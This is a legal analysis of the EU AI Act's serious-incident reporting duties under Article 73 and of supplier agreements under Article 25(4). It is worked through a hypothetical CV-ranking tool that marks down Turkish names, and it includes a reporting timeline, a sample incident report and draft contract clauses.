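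According to the European Commission, a system malfunctions whenever it does not perform as described in its technical documentation, so a misclassification or a sharp drop in accuracy counts. But the firm has to report a malfunction under Article 73 only if it has led to harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, calls an event that could have caused harm but did not a "hazard", and Article 73 does not cover hazards. If the firm finds a discriminatory scoring rule before any employer has used it, it has nothing to report under Article 73. If employers are already using the rule, the firm may have to inform the authority of a risk under Article 20 even before the rule harms anyone.

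The infrastructure category covers only irreversible disruption. It would include the loss of a substation that takes years to replace, but not a power cut that engineers repair overnight. If the provider cannot tell after two days whether the disruption is irreversible, the Commission still wants an initial report.

The fundamental rights category is the relevant one for the CV-ranking tool. Unlike the other three categories, it does not contain the word "serious", so a literal reading would cover a single unlawful rejection. The Commission argues for a narrow reading because the duty concerns only serious incidents and because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Its examples of reportable cases are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric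 system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

It is sensible to limit which interferences with fundamental rights must be reported, but "on a large scale" is the wrong test. If a facial recognition system misidentified one person and the police held that person for a week, the interference with a fundamental right would be grave but not on a large scale, so nobody would have to report it under the draft. Under the OECD's definition, a violation of human rights must be "serious", but there is no minimum number of people affected. The Commission could fix this by requiring reports of interference that is either grave or large in scale.

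### What "directly or indirectly" covers

The European Commission uses a "but for" test, under which a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the malfunction. A malfunction can meet this test even when someone else's decision comes between it and the harm. If software misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient suffers, the software has indirectly caused the harm. In another of the Commission's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and an employer who trusts its list considers only those who pass.

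Swapping the name on a CV can show whether the name lowered the score. It is less certain whether the lower score kept the applicant from getting an interview, because the recruiter might have rejected that person anyway.

Under Article 73(2), a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link between the system and the harm is enough to require a report. The draft treats this as interchangeable with "more probable" than not, which is a higher standard. If a provider thinks there is a 30% chance that its system caused the harm, that could well be a reasonable likelihood, though it is not more probable than not. The lower standard makes more sense for an early warning system, since the provider can still withdraw a report that turns out to be mistaken. After a death, Article 73(4) sets a still lower standard and requires the provider to report as soon as it suspects a link.

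The Commission also excludes harm from "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users, but harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse can still be reportable. An employer that runs Polish CVs through a tool meant for English and German is making a mistake the provider should expect, so the resulting harm could be reportable. Providers will often be tempted to call a user's mistake unexpected, and the draft has no test for deciding whether it was.

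According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), companies had widely criticised the definition's vague terms before the draft, which make it hard to design reporting procedures. The draft's examples and "but for" test address part of this criticism, but its only numerical threshold is the 5% for property.

### How long the provider has

The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days are maximums, counted from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Weekends count towards these limits because Article 73 sets them in days, whereas Article 79 uses working days.

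The draft does not define "aware", but the 15-day limit must start when the provider learns of an event that may be a serious incident, and run while it investigates. A provider could argue that it is not aware of a *serious* incident until it has proved that its system caused the harm. But it must report immediately once it has that proof, so a 15-day limit that started only then would be pointless.

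It is also unclear whose awareness starts the reporting period. If the employer's did, the firm could miss a deadline before it had heard of the problem. "Where applicable" more plausibly refers to cases where the employer cannot reach the firm and has to report in its place. The European Commission's explanation of the 15-day limit supports this reading because it mentions only the provider, but its explanation of the infrastructure limit uses "provider/deployer".

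Article 73(2) also requires the time taken to report to reflect the severity of the incident. This is better read as requiring faster reports of more severe incidents, because the article gives less time for a death than for an injury. Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, thinks a provider could instead use severity to justify a delay. Karathanasis is right, however, that without thresholds national authorities may judge severity differently.

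The two-day limit for a "widespread infringement" will probably surprise many providers. The definition in Article 3(61) covers, among other cases, an operator that harms people's collective interests in the same way in at least three member states at once. The Commission adds that the infringement must also be a serious incident. Its examples of collective interests are public health, environmental protection and democratic institutions, but equal treatment in hiring is also an interest many people share. A cloud service usually runs the same version everywhere, so if it discriminates in one country, it probably does so in all of them. A firm with customers in three member states would then have two days to report the incident instead of fifteen.

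### A biased ranking in March 2028

Suppose the small firm is German and its 50 customers are in Germany, Austria and the Netherlands. On 10 January 2028, the developer of its model releases an update that makes it give slightly lower scores to CVs with Turkish or Arabic names. About a tenth of applicants have such names. The firm's weekly check re-ranks 3,000 stored applications, and nine of the 600 in the top fifth drop out of it. Nobody investigates, because that is 1.5% and the firm's plan requires action only above 2%.

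| Date in 2028 | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | An employer in Vienna | After an applicant complains, tests 20 CVs with a German name and then a Turkish one. The Turkish version scores lower in 18 pairs. The employer switches off ranking and informs the firm and the Austrian authority |
| Tuesday 7 March | The firm | Saves the current version and all logs. Tells the Austrian authority that it will switch off ranking for every customer, then does so |
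| Wednesday 8 March | The firm | Puts Turkish names on the 600 stored applications in the top fifth, and 90 drop out. Sends an incomplete report to the authorities in all three countries |
| Wednesday 8 March | The authorities | Inform the Commission and their national equality bodies |
| By Wednesday 15 March | The authorities | Take measures, such as ordering the firm to keep ranking off until it has shown that a correction works |
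| Thursday 16 March | The firm | Tells the authorities what it wants to change, then tests a version that removes names before the model reads the CV |
| Tuesday 21 March | The firm | Sends the complete report, with the cause, a risk assessment and the correction |
| Monday 3 April | The firm and employers | The firm switches ranking on again with the authorities' agreement. Employers re-rank vacancies that are still open |

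A split as uneven as 18 to 2 would occur by chance only about once in 2,500 tests, so on Monday the employer has good reason to suspect a risk. It probably cannot tell whether this is a serious incident in the Commission's sense. In the eight weeks since the update it has had about 250 applicants, of whom about 25 had affected names. About five of these belonged in the top fifth, and by the firm's figures the tool would have pushed out at most one of them, which is not a large scale. The employer should report a suspected risk and leave the classification to the firm. The European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for a deployer, and considers a provider unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

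On Tuesday the firm has two duties. Article 20 requires it to correct the tool at once. Article 73(6) requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. These duties conflict little, because the firm does not need the authorities' permission and an email before the change is enough. The Commission extends the rule in Article 73(6) beyond investigations to any change that could hamper the authority's assessment, and mentions software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs. Switching off ranking is a configuration change, so the firm is right to inform the authorities first.

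Saving the evidence may be harder. The firm can copy its scoring rules, instructions to the model and logs, and stop the automatic deletion of older records, but it cannot copy the model itself, which runs on someone else's servers. If the developer replaces the January version in April, nobody outside that company will be able to reproduce the fault. On Tuesday, the firm should ask the developer to keep the January version available.

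On Wednesday the firm's own test makes a causal link likely, so the report is due immediately. Its records also show that employers in three countries used the same version, which probably makes the infringement widespread. On the strictest reading, the two-day reporting period began with the employer's call on Monday and ends on Wednesday. On a more lenient reading, it begins when the firm discovers the pattern and ends on Friday. A report on Wednesday would meet either deadline, and this first report could be short.

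> On 6 March an employer in Austria told us that our tool scored CVs lower when they had a Turkish name. We confirmed this in our own tests on 8 March. We think it began with a model update on 10 January. Fifty employers in Austria, Germany and the Netherlands used this version. We estimate that about 40 applicants lost a place in the top fifth, but we have not yet identified them. We switched off ranking for all customers on 7 March and have kept our settings and all logs. We do not know the cause. We will report again by 21 March.

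Article 73(5) allows an incomplete report and sets no date for the complete one. Karathanasis assumes the complete report is due within the original limit. An incomplete report would then be of little use in a two-day case, where the firm can hardly finish an investigation in time. The firm's promise to send the complete report by 21 March, 15 days after the employer's call, is a reasonable substitute for the missing deadline.

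The estimate of 40 comes from the firm's logs. Its 50 customers receive 20,000 applications a quarter, so about 12,300 arrived in the eight weeks. About 1,230 had affected names, and about 246 of those would have ranked in the top fifth without the penalty. In the firm's test, 15% of such applications dropped out of the top fifth, which gives 37 people. The tool therefore scored 12,300 people, gave 1,230 of them lower scores because of their names and may have kept 37 from getting an interview. The Commission's draft doesn't specify which of these numbers determines whether the scale is large, so a firm that chose the smallest could persuade itself that it had nothing to report. The best choice is 1,230, because scoring someone lower for their name is unequal treatment whether or not it changes the outcome.

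Removing names may not fully solve the problem, because a model can infer ethnic origin from a person's school or languages. The test on 16 March should therefore vary those details too. Article 73, like Article 20, does not require anyone to tell the 37 applicants, so those with a discrimination claim are unlikely to know about it.

### What the authorities can do with a report

The authority has seven days from the report to take "appropriate measures" under the EU's general market surveillance regulation. According to Karathanasis, these include withdrawing or recalling a system that presents a serious risk if there is no other effective way to remove the risk. The authority must base its decision on the nature and likelihood of the hazard. It cannot call a risk serious merely because a safer product exists. In the example, ranking is already off, so an order to keep it off would probably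 be enough.

Seven days will rarely be enough to find the cause, but the authority has wider powers to investigate, set out in the amended provisions reprinted by Osborne Clarke. Under Article 74(12), the provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, remotely if appropriate. To see the source code, the authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess conformity, and have tried everything else. The European Commission expects providers to answer authorities within 24 hours.

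The small firm has never seen the data behind the model, so it cannot give that data to the authority. If this prevents the authority from finishing its investigation despite all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3) to obtain the information. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This could easily delay the explanation of the January update until May, long after the authority has had to decide on its first measures.

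The equality bodies that the authorities informed on 8 March can read the file. If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, an equality body can ask the authority to organise technical testing, and the authority must do so within a reasonable time. The three authorities can also investigate jointly, with the AI Office coordinating. A joint investigation would suit this example well because the authorities might otherwise each order a different correction to the same software.

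Article 82 lets the authority order measures for a tool that presents a risk, even if the tool meets every requirement of the Act. The firm therefore cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that no article limits gaps between ethnic groups.

If the model developer had itself sold the tool, it would report only to the AI Office. The Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, even if the harm occurred elsewhere. For example, an Irish authority might receive a report about job applicants in Vienna. The Austrian authority is better placed to question the employer but has no right to receive a copy automatically.

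### Systems with other reporting rules

Article 73(10) limits the reporting duty for medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights. If a sepsis alert misses a case and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under medical device law, not Article 73. If the alert systematically misses sepsis in patients of one ethnic group, Article 73 may apply as well. The ten-day limit for reporting deaths will therefore matter mainly outside medical devices, for example when software that ranks emergency calls sends an ambulance too late.

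Article 73(9) applies the same limit to Annex III systems whose providers are subject to "equivalent" reporting duties under other EU laws. Karathanasis pointed out in 2024 that nobody had defined equivalence. The Commission's draft names specific laws but gives no test for equivalence. One is the directive on critical entities, which requires a notification within 24 hours. Another is the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which requires a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. For finance, the draft names the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers major IT failures.

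This answer goes too far for critical infrastructure. Article 73(9) concerns providers that themselves have equivalent duties. The directives mostly bind the operators of power grids and waterworks, and a software company that sells those operators an AI system may have no such duty. In its draft, the European Commission nevertheless concludes that AI systems used in managing critical infrastructure fall under Article 73 only where fundamental rights are at stake. If that were right, the two-day limit for irreversible disruption would cover almost no cases. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Commission needs to drop one of these positions in the final version, and it should keep the duty wherever the provider itself reports to nobody else.

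The Commission gives examples of the rights cases that remain. In one, a system that decides where to cut power during shortages relies on a stand-in for household income, so poor districts lose electricity first. In another, a credit model uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. An operator's report about outages or a bank's report about failed servers would be unlikely to reveal either problem.

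Other Annex I products, such as lifts and toys, get no such reduction. Their makers may have to report the same accident under both the AI Act and their sector's law. The draft still includes machinery in this group, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to Section B.

### One event, several reports

The biased ranking in the example is not a data breach, because nobody lost, altered or disclosed personal data without authorisation. Suppose instead that an attacker breaks into the firm's servers, copies the CVs and changes the scoring rules so that the tool rejects people with Turkish names. The employers would normally have 72 hours to notify their data protection authorities under Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation. The firm would have to submit its reports under Article 73 of the AI Act within two days. If the firm also sells software that employers install, it may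 have to report the attack under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

Three kinds of authority would receive different accounts of the same attack, in three countries. They need different information because one has to protect the applicants' data, another has to warn other companies about the vulnerability, and the market surveillance authority has to deal with the ranking. But a firm of ten people will spend the first two days filling in forms when it should be restoring its system. The European Commission has said only that it will specify later how these laws interact. At the least, it could let a provider send a single report under Article 73 for all the member states concerned, as providers supervised by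 the AI Office already do.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) note in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed a July 2026 incident to the Office.

### Breaches of rights that nobody notices

A missing interview is harder to notice than a death. The one in Vienna came to light only because an applicant complained and a recruiter tested 20 CVs. All the time limits in Article 73 start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never compares groups of applicants can stay unaware and never miss a deadline. The draft has no rule for a provider that should have known about an incident but did not. Only Article 72 requires providers to look for incidents, and how much it requires depends on a monitoring plan that each provider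 writes for itself.

The "large scale" test makes this worse. A provider that collects little data from employers will see a few isolated complaints, none of which it has to report. The Commission could reduce the problem by adding that a provider counts as aware of whatever its monitoring plan would have shown if carried out properly.

Reporting a breach of rights also requires a legal judgement. Giving job applicants lower scores because they have Turkish names is plainly unlawful. A rule that penalises career breaks is harder to judge, because EU law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages women if the employer can justify it objectively, and a court may take years to decide. Article 73's standard of "reasonable likelihood" applies to the causal link between the system and the incident, not to whether anyone broke the law. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise the firm to wait for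 a court ruling, and the report would then come too late to serve as a warning. The Commission should apply the "reasonable likelihood" standard to the breach as well.

The firm's staff may know more than the firm reports. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, so an engineer who has seen the name test and thinks the firm is hiding it is legally protected if they report it to the authority.

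### Fines for not reporting

The Act sets no specific fine for a provider under national supervision that breaks Article 73. Article 99(4), in the text Osborne Clarke reprint, lists the provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and Article 73 is not among them. Article 99(1) leaves penalties for other infringements to the member states, which must make them "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The firm in the example could therefore face three different penalties for the same late report.

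A provider that does not report a serious incident will often also break a provision listed in Article 99(4). That list covers the provider's obligations in Article 16, which include taking corrective action and informing the authorities of a risk under Article 20. Article 16 also requires a quality management system, which must contain a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A firm that has no such procedure, or that conceals a continuing risk, can therefore face the higher fines. If a firm corrects the tool at once but reports three weeks late, it probably faces only the penalties set by national law.

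For providers under the AI Office, however, the new Article 75c applies the fines of up to €15 million or 3% to breaches of any applicable provision of the Act, expressly including those that Article 99(4) does not list. A model developer that sold its own CV-ranking tool could therefore be fined up to that level for a late report, while the small firm could not. The only apparent reason for this difference is the order in which the legislators wrote the two articles.

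The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the firm has an annual turnover of €2 million, its maximum under Article 99(4) is €60,000. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, which for this firm means €20,000. A misleading first report is not a reply to a request, so this fine would apply only to the firm's answers to any later questions from the authority.

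An authority that sets a fine must consider how it learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company reported it, and what the company did to reduce the harm. This gives the company a reason to report in doubtful cases, though a weak one if it expects that nobody will find out. Losing customers after a report could easily cost a company of this size more than €60,000.

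## The contract between a provider and its suppliers

When the small firm discovered that its tool marked down Turkish names, it had to ask the model developer to keep the January version available. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that Article 73 requires a provider to cooperate with the authorities but creates no such duty between the companies in the chain, so whether the developer has to help depends on its contract with the firm. Article 25(4) requires such a contract from 2 December 2027.

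### What the agreement must contain

The amended text on the European Commission's page requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components or processes for it. Both parties must specify in the agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. For the firm, this means one agreement with the model developer and another with the cloud company. A model was arguably a component already, but the Omnibus removed the doubt by adding the words "AI model". During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to developers of general-purpose models.

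The agreement has to cover only "necessary" help, so the firm must be able to tie each request to one of its own duties. Schnurr suggests what this help could include. For risk management, the firm may need to know which risks the developer has identified and how it tested for them. For data governance, it may need to know what kind of data the model learned from and whether anyone checked it for bias. For accuracy, it helps to know how performance varies between uses and what tends to make it worse. The developer may ignore questions unrelated to these duties, such as questions about its future prices.

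The help must also be based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the Act does not define. This partly limits what the firm can demand. It cannot require a full explanation of why a large model scored a CV at 62 rather than 65, because nobody can yet give one. The standard should also set a minimum. Many model developers already number their versions and announce when they will retire one, so a developer could hardly call a request for this information excessive. Practice will improve, so a contract that runs for several years should refer to current practice rather than a list fixed at signature.

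One weakness is that the article only requires the parties to "specify" the help. On a literal reading, a developer that signs a good agreement and then ignores it has broken the contract but perhaps not the Act. An authority could answer that the agreement is meant to enable the provider to comply, and that an ignored agreement fails to do so. The provider shouldn't rely on that argument succeeding and should write its own remedies into the contract, such as the right to terminate immediately and recover any prepayments.

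### Open-source suppliers

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the firm uses an open-source program to turn PDF files into text, the volunteers who maintain it owe the firm nothing under this provision. The exemption is sensible, since few people would maintain free software if every commercial user could demand a contract.

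The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. If the firm downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer must still make a written agreement with the firm. The exclusion makes sense because a model that reads every CV affects the ranking far more than a PDF converter does. But the developer may have thousands of anonymous users who pay it nothing. It could probably satisfy the article most easily by attaching standard terms to the licence and offering a mailing list for new versions and known faults. The firm also needs less help in this case because it holds its own copy of the model. Nobody can change the version without the firm's knowledge, and the firm can preserve the copy for an investigation.

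Schnurr notes that many web services are free of charge but have no open-source licence, so the exemption doesn't cover them.

### Fines on both sides

The original Act set no EU-wide fine for breaching Article 25(4). The European Parliament and Council added Article 25(4) to the list in Article 99(4) through the Omnibus, so breaches carry the same maximum fines as the other provisions on that list, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. The maximum for a model developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million, while the firm's maximum is still €60,000.

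Because the duty falls on both parties, the firm could face a fine for lacking an agreement that the developer refused to sign. Article 99(7) gives it some protection by requiring the authority that sets a fine to consider the firm's size, market share and degree of responsibility. A firm that can produce three unanswered requests for an agreement would probably pay little or nothing, so it should make those requests in writing and keep copies.

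The new fine covers "providers and operators". The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider. A company that only sells data or rents out servers is none of these, so it may not be subject to the fine even though Article 25(4) binds it. The law is also unclear about who would fine the model developer. National authorities impose fines under Article 99, while Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models for infringing "the relevant provisions" of the Act. The Act does not specify whether these provisions include Article 25(4).

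### Model terms that do not exist yet

The AI Office may develop voluntary model terms for these agreements. If it does, it must take account of the needs of particular sectors and publish the terms free of charge in an easily usable electronic format. It doesn't appear to have published any by December 2026, and in June Schnurr still described them as something the Office might develop. The Omnibus sets no date for the Commission's guidelines on Article 25 or Article 26, though the list reposted by the European Office of Cyprus includes the Article 25 guidelines among the plans for 2026.

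Two existing sets of clauses can serve as a starting point. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document for public bodies that buy AI systems, with a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's official position. According to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the updated version appeared on 5 March 2025 and is not binding. A town hall could use it to buy the CV-ranking tool, but it covers that purchase rather than the firm's contract with the model developer. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024), a private template, is closer to what the firm needs because it has a clause on third parties that supply providers. However, it dates from October 2024 and so does not reflect the new fines.

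### Trade secrets

A supplier asked for test results or training data will often reply that they are trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets, intellectual property and confidential business information, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, not paragraph 4, which requires the written agreement. Under paragraph 4, the supplier's protection rests on Recital 88, which says that suppliers should help without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but cannot by itself create an exemption.

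The omission looks like a drafting mistake. Paragraph 3 sets out when a product manufacturer counts as the provider of an AI safety component, and it does not require anyone to disclose anything. The legislators probably meant paragraph 4. The Omnibus amended paragraphs 2 and 4 but left paragraph 5 unchanged.

In practice the difference may be small, because the parties negotiate the agreement and can include a confidentiality clause. The difference matters when a supplier refuses to disclose anything. Under paragraph 4, a supplier can't refuse just because it has trade secrets. It has to find a way to give the provider what it needs, for example by describing a known fault without revealing the data that caused it.

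### What the model's documentation already supplies

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that build the model into their own AI systems, so a provider that uses such a model starts with some information. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

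Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares this documentation to a "model card", a standard description of a model's known failures and test results, including results for different groups of people. The comparison is too generous because Annex XII does not list test results for different groups, although the article's general aim, a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, might cover them. Teichmann is right that the arrangement depends on how complete the developer's documentation is.

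The firm could learn from the documentation that the model accepts CVs of up to a certain length and was trained mostly on web pages. It would probably not learn whether the model scores a CV lower when the name is Turkish. Article 53(1)(b) also does not give the firm access to logs, a chance to test the next version before the switch, or a deadline for answers when something has gone wrong. Schnurr calls the documentation a natural starting point and accepts that high-risk systems may need more, because the same documents have to serve every customer, including those with no high-risk use.

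The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to meet this duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, its transparency chapter aims to get information to both the AI Office and the companies that build on a model. But the chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), reserves part of its documentation form for the authorities. They can request that part through the AI Office for reasons that include checking a high-risk system whose provider did not develop the model. An official investigating that provider could therefore read information about the model that the provider has never seen, and must keep it confidential.

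Developers of open models don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, so a firm that builds on an ordinary open model may have only Article 25(4) to rely on.

### When the supplier has a supplier

So far the firm has known its suppliers and dealt with them directly. Schnurr examines three longer supply chains, which are still simpler than many real ones.

Suppose the firm builds its tool on an office assistant, a general-purpose AI system that another company sells. The assistant runs on a third company's model, as in Schnurr's example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses an OpenAI model. The assistant's maker can tell the firm if it adds a filter that cuts off long CVs, but if the model starts to give lower scores to applicants with Turkish names, the maker may know no more about it than the firm does.

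Information could reach the firm in two ways. With direct sharing, the model developer and the assistant's maker each make an agreement with the firm. With link-by-link sharing, the developer informs the maker, which informs the firm. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system, which suggests direct sharing. Schnurr prefers link-by-link sharing and finds some support for it in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". This support is weak, because the article itself covers anything "used or integrated" in the system. The practical argument for link-by-link sharing is much stronger, because the developer has no dealings with the firm and may never have heard of it, and the firm may not know which model the assistant uses.

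Link-by-link sharing also leaves a gap between the assistant's maker and the model developer. Because the assistant is not a high-risk system, Article 25(4) does not require them to have an agreement. The maker is entitled to the documentation under Article 53(1)(b), but the Act gives it no right to logs or to answers after an incident. Schnurr acknowledges that the article is "largely silent" on this part of the chain and asks for guidance.

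Warnings can also get lost or delayed on the way. If the developer and the assistant's maker each pass on nine relevant warnings in ten, about 81 in 100 reach the firm. With four companies in the chain before the firm, each passing on warnings at the same rate, only about 66 do. The firm's 50 customers together receive about 220 applications a day. If the assistant's maker took a week to pass on a warning about the January update, the tool would rank about 1,500 more people in that time, some 150 of them with affected names.

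### A rented model with the firm's own additions

Now suppose the firm rents the model through a cloud company and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a narrower task. For this, the firm buys a few thousand old CVs with recruiters' scores from a data company. The tool also looks up foreign qualifications in a table that another company updates every night. The firm has contracts with the cloud company and both data companies, but not with the model developer.

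The firm may fine-tune the model once a year, while the table changes every day. If the table's owner mistakenly deletes the entry for a Polish vocational diploma, applicants who hold it will drop in the ranking even though the model hasn't changed, and the cloud company would see nothing unusual. Direct sharing works well for the table because the firm already pays its owner and can ask for a list of deletions. The firm depends on the cloud company to forward news about the model.

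Fine-tuning creates a problem that neither method of sharing solves. If the developer corrects a fault in the original model, the firm's adapted copy still has the fault until the firm repeats the fine-tuning on the corrected version. A notice that the fault has been fixed may therefore not apply to the firm's copy. The firm may also become the provider of the adapted model. Teichmann explains that Recital 109 then lets it document only its changes and rely on the original documentation for the rest, so the firm's documentation will have any gaps that are in the developer's.

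The same chain makes logs harder to obtain. Article 19 requires the firm to keep only the logs under its control, and Schnurr notes that a provider typically can't see the logs a supplier generates when the provider calls the supplier's model over the internet. The firm knows that it sent a CV at 10:14 and received a score of 62, but only the cloud company can confirm which version of the model produced the score.

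### An agent that searches the web

Information sharing is hardest when the tool uses an AI agent. According to the European Commission, the ordinary rules for AI systems and models apply to agents because the Act does not treat them as a separate category. For example, an agent in the CV-ranking tool might use a search engine to find out what each applicant's former employers do, then read whatever websites look useful.

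The search company doesn't know that its results affect who gets a job. The connection lasts a second, and the firm may learn only afterwards which sites the agent read. Direct sharing fails because nobody can sign an agreement in advance with a website the agent has not yet chosen. Link-by-link sharing also fails because it needs an initial contract, and the website has at most general terms of use. Yet the article covers services "used" in a high-risk system, and a search engine is plainly such a service. Schnurr leaves open whether such services should be exempt.

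It would be reasonable to exempt the search company, which can't be expected to warn every agent's owner about every change in its results. But the exemption should not relieve the firm, which chose to let the agent search. The firm can restrict the agent to a short list of services and store a copy of what each one returned. It can also re-rank some of its 3,000 test applications with fresh search results to see whether the order changes. If the firm can't say what its agent reads about applicants, it should not use the agent to rank them.

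Some tools combine several agents, each with its own model. Schnurr's example is a financial adviser with separate agents for data analysis, trading strategy, execution and risk. Together, such agents can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Even perfect documentation for each model would then leave out the most important risk, which only the provider that combines the agents can test for.

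Across these cases, passing information from each company to the next in the supply chain seems the better default because it at least follows existing contracts. Urgent warnings need a shorter route. A model developer could publish known faults on a public page, so that firms using the model would not depend on the company that sold them access to pass on the warning. Security weaknesses are an exception, since attackers would read the page too.

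### A draft for the CV-ranking tool

Schnurr distinguishes information that the supplier sends unasked from information that the provider must request. The provider can't request a warning about a fault it doesn't know about, so the supplier has to send that unasked. But only the provider knows which of the system's scores look suspicious, so it has to request the logs for those scores. The monitoring part of an agreement between the provider and a model developer might look like this.

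| Subject | Draft clause | Who must act first |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new version, lets the provider test it during that time, and keeps the old version available for 90 days after the change. For an urgent security fix, it gives notice the same day. | Supplier, unasked |
| Known faults | The supplier reports any fault that could affect how the model assesses people within two working days of confirming it, or within 24 hours if the fault has contributed to a serious incident. | Supplier, unasked |
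| Logs | For each request, the supplier records the time, request number, model version and settings, and keeps these records for 12 months. It does not keep the CVs. It sends records within five working days. | Provider, by request |
| Questions | The supplier answers within ten working days, or within 24 hours if the provider suspects a serious incident. | Provider, by request |
| Evidence | The supplier keeps a version available for six months if it may have contributed to a serious incident. | Provider, by request |
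| Reports to the supplier | The provider reports any fault that seems to come from the model within two working days, with invented CVs that reproduce it. The supplier may warn other customers without naming the provider. | Provider, unasked |
| Confidentiality | Each party keeps the other's information confidential but may give it to the authorities. The provider may also tell employers what they need to know to use the tool safely. | Applies to both at all times |

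In the earlier example, the developer released the faulty update on 10 January 2028. Under this agreement, the firm would have heard of it by 11 December and could have tested it for a month. The notice would have helped only if the firm had done more than its usual weekly check, which would still have shown only nine of 600 applications falling out of the top fifth, below the firm's threshold. To find the fault, the firm would have had to put Turkish names on those 600 applications, as it eventually did in March. That test costs €6 if processing a CV costs one cent.

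The log clause deliberately requires little data, because the firm has its own copies of the CVs and can reconstruct what happened from a request number and a model version. If the supplier also kept the CVs, another company would be storing personal data unnecessarily. Keeping the logs for 12 months leaves time to confirm a gap between groups that emerges slowly.

The 24-hour limit for incidents matches the time the Commission's draft guidance gives the firm to answer an authority. The firm cannot meet that deadline for a question about the model if the developer takes ten days to reply. A ten-person firm could hardly promise a 24-hour reply at weekends, but a large model developer already has staff on call.

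Article 25(4) requires suppliers to help providers, but not the reverse, so without the clause on reports to the supplier, the firm could correct its own tool without telling the developer. It might prefer this to avoid creating evidence or helping competitors that use the same model. But the developer is often the only company that can remove the cause of the problem. If the firm rents the model through a cloud company, the contract should let it send these reports directly to the developer, because a report that stays in the cloud company's support queue doesn't help anyone else. Schnurr also wants information to flow from providers to suppliers.

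A supplier will usually prefer a broader confidentiality clause that covers everything it sends. The firm should refuse such a clause if it has no exceptions. If the developer tells the firm that the model marks down certain names, Article 20 may require the firm to inform the employers and the authority, and a contract cannot cancel that duty.

### Sending secrets to someone else

Schnurr suggests that the supplier could disclose very sensitive material to an authority or an independent expert instead of the provider. The expert would check the material and tell the provider only the result. This suits evidence that the supplier has done something properly, such as checking its training data for bias. The provider can then record the expert's confirmation without seeing the data.

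Giving information only to an authority doesn't suit warnings. If the developer reported the fault with Turkish names this way, the firm would keep ranking people with a tool it believed to be sound. Schnurr also recognises a legal problem. Article 25(4) exists to let the provider comply with the Act, so information that goes only to an authority does not obviously satisfy it. Schnurr thinks guidance could allow this. That seems optimistic, since guidance can interpret a duty but cannot change whom a company owes it to. The expert is easier to accommodate, because the parties can name one in the contract.

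### Should only direct partners be bound?

Schnurr's most important proposal is that Article 25(4) should bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider "concerning that system". Otherwise, Schnurr argues, strict rules written for a few sensitive uses would spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might stop selling to makers of valuable high-risk products such as medical software. Suppliers could also receive so many speculative requests that they would take longer to answer serious ones.

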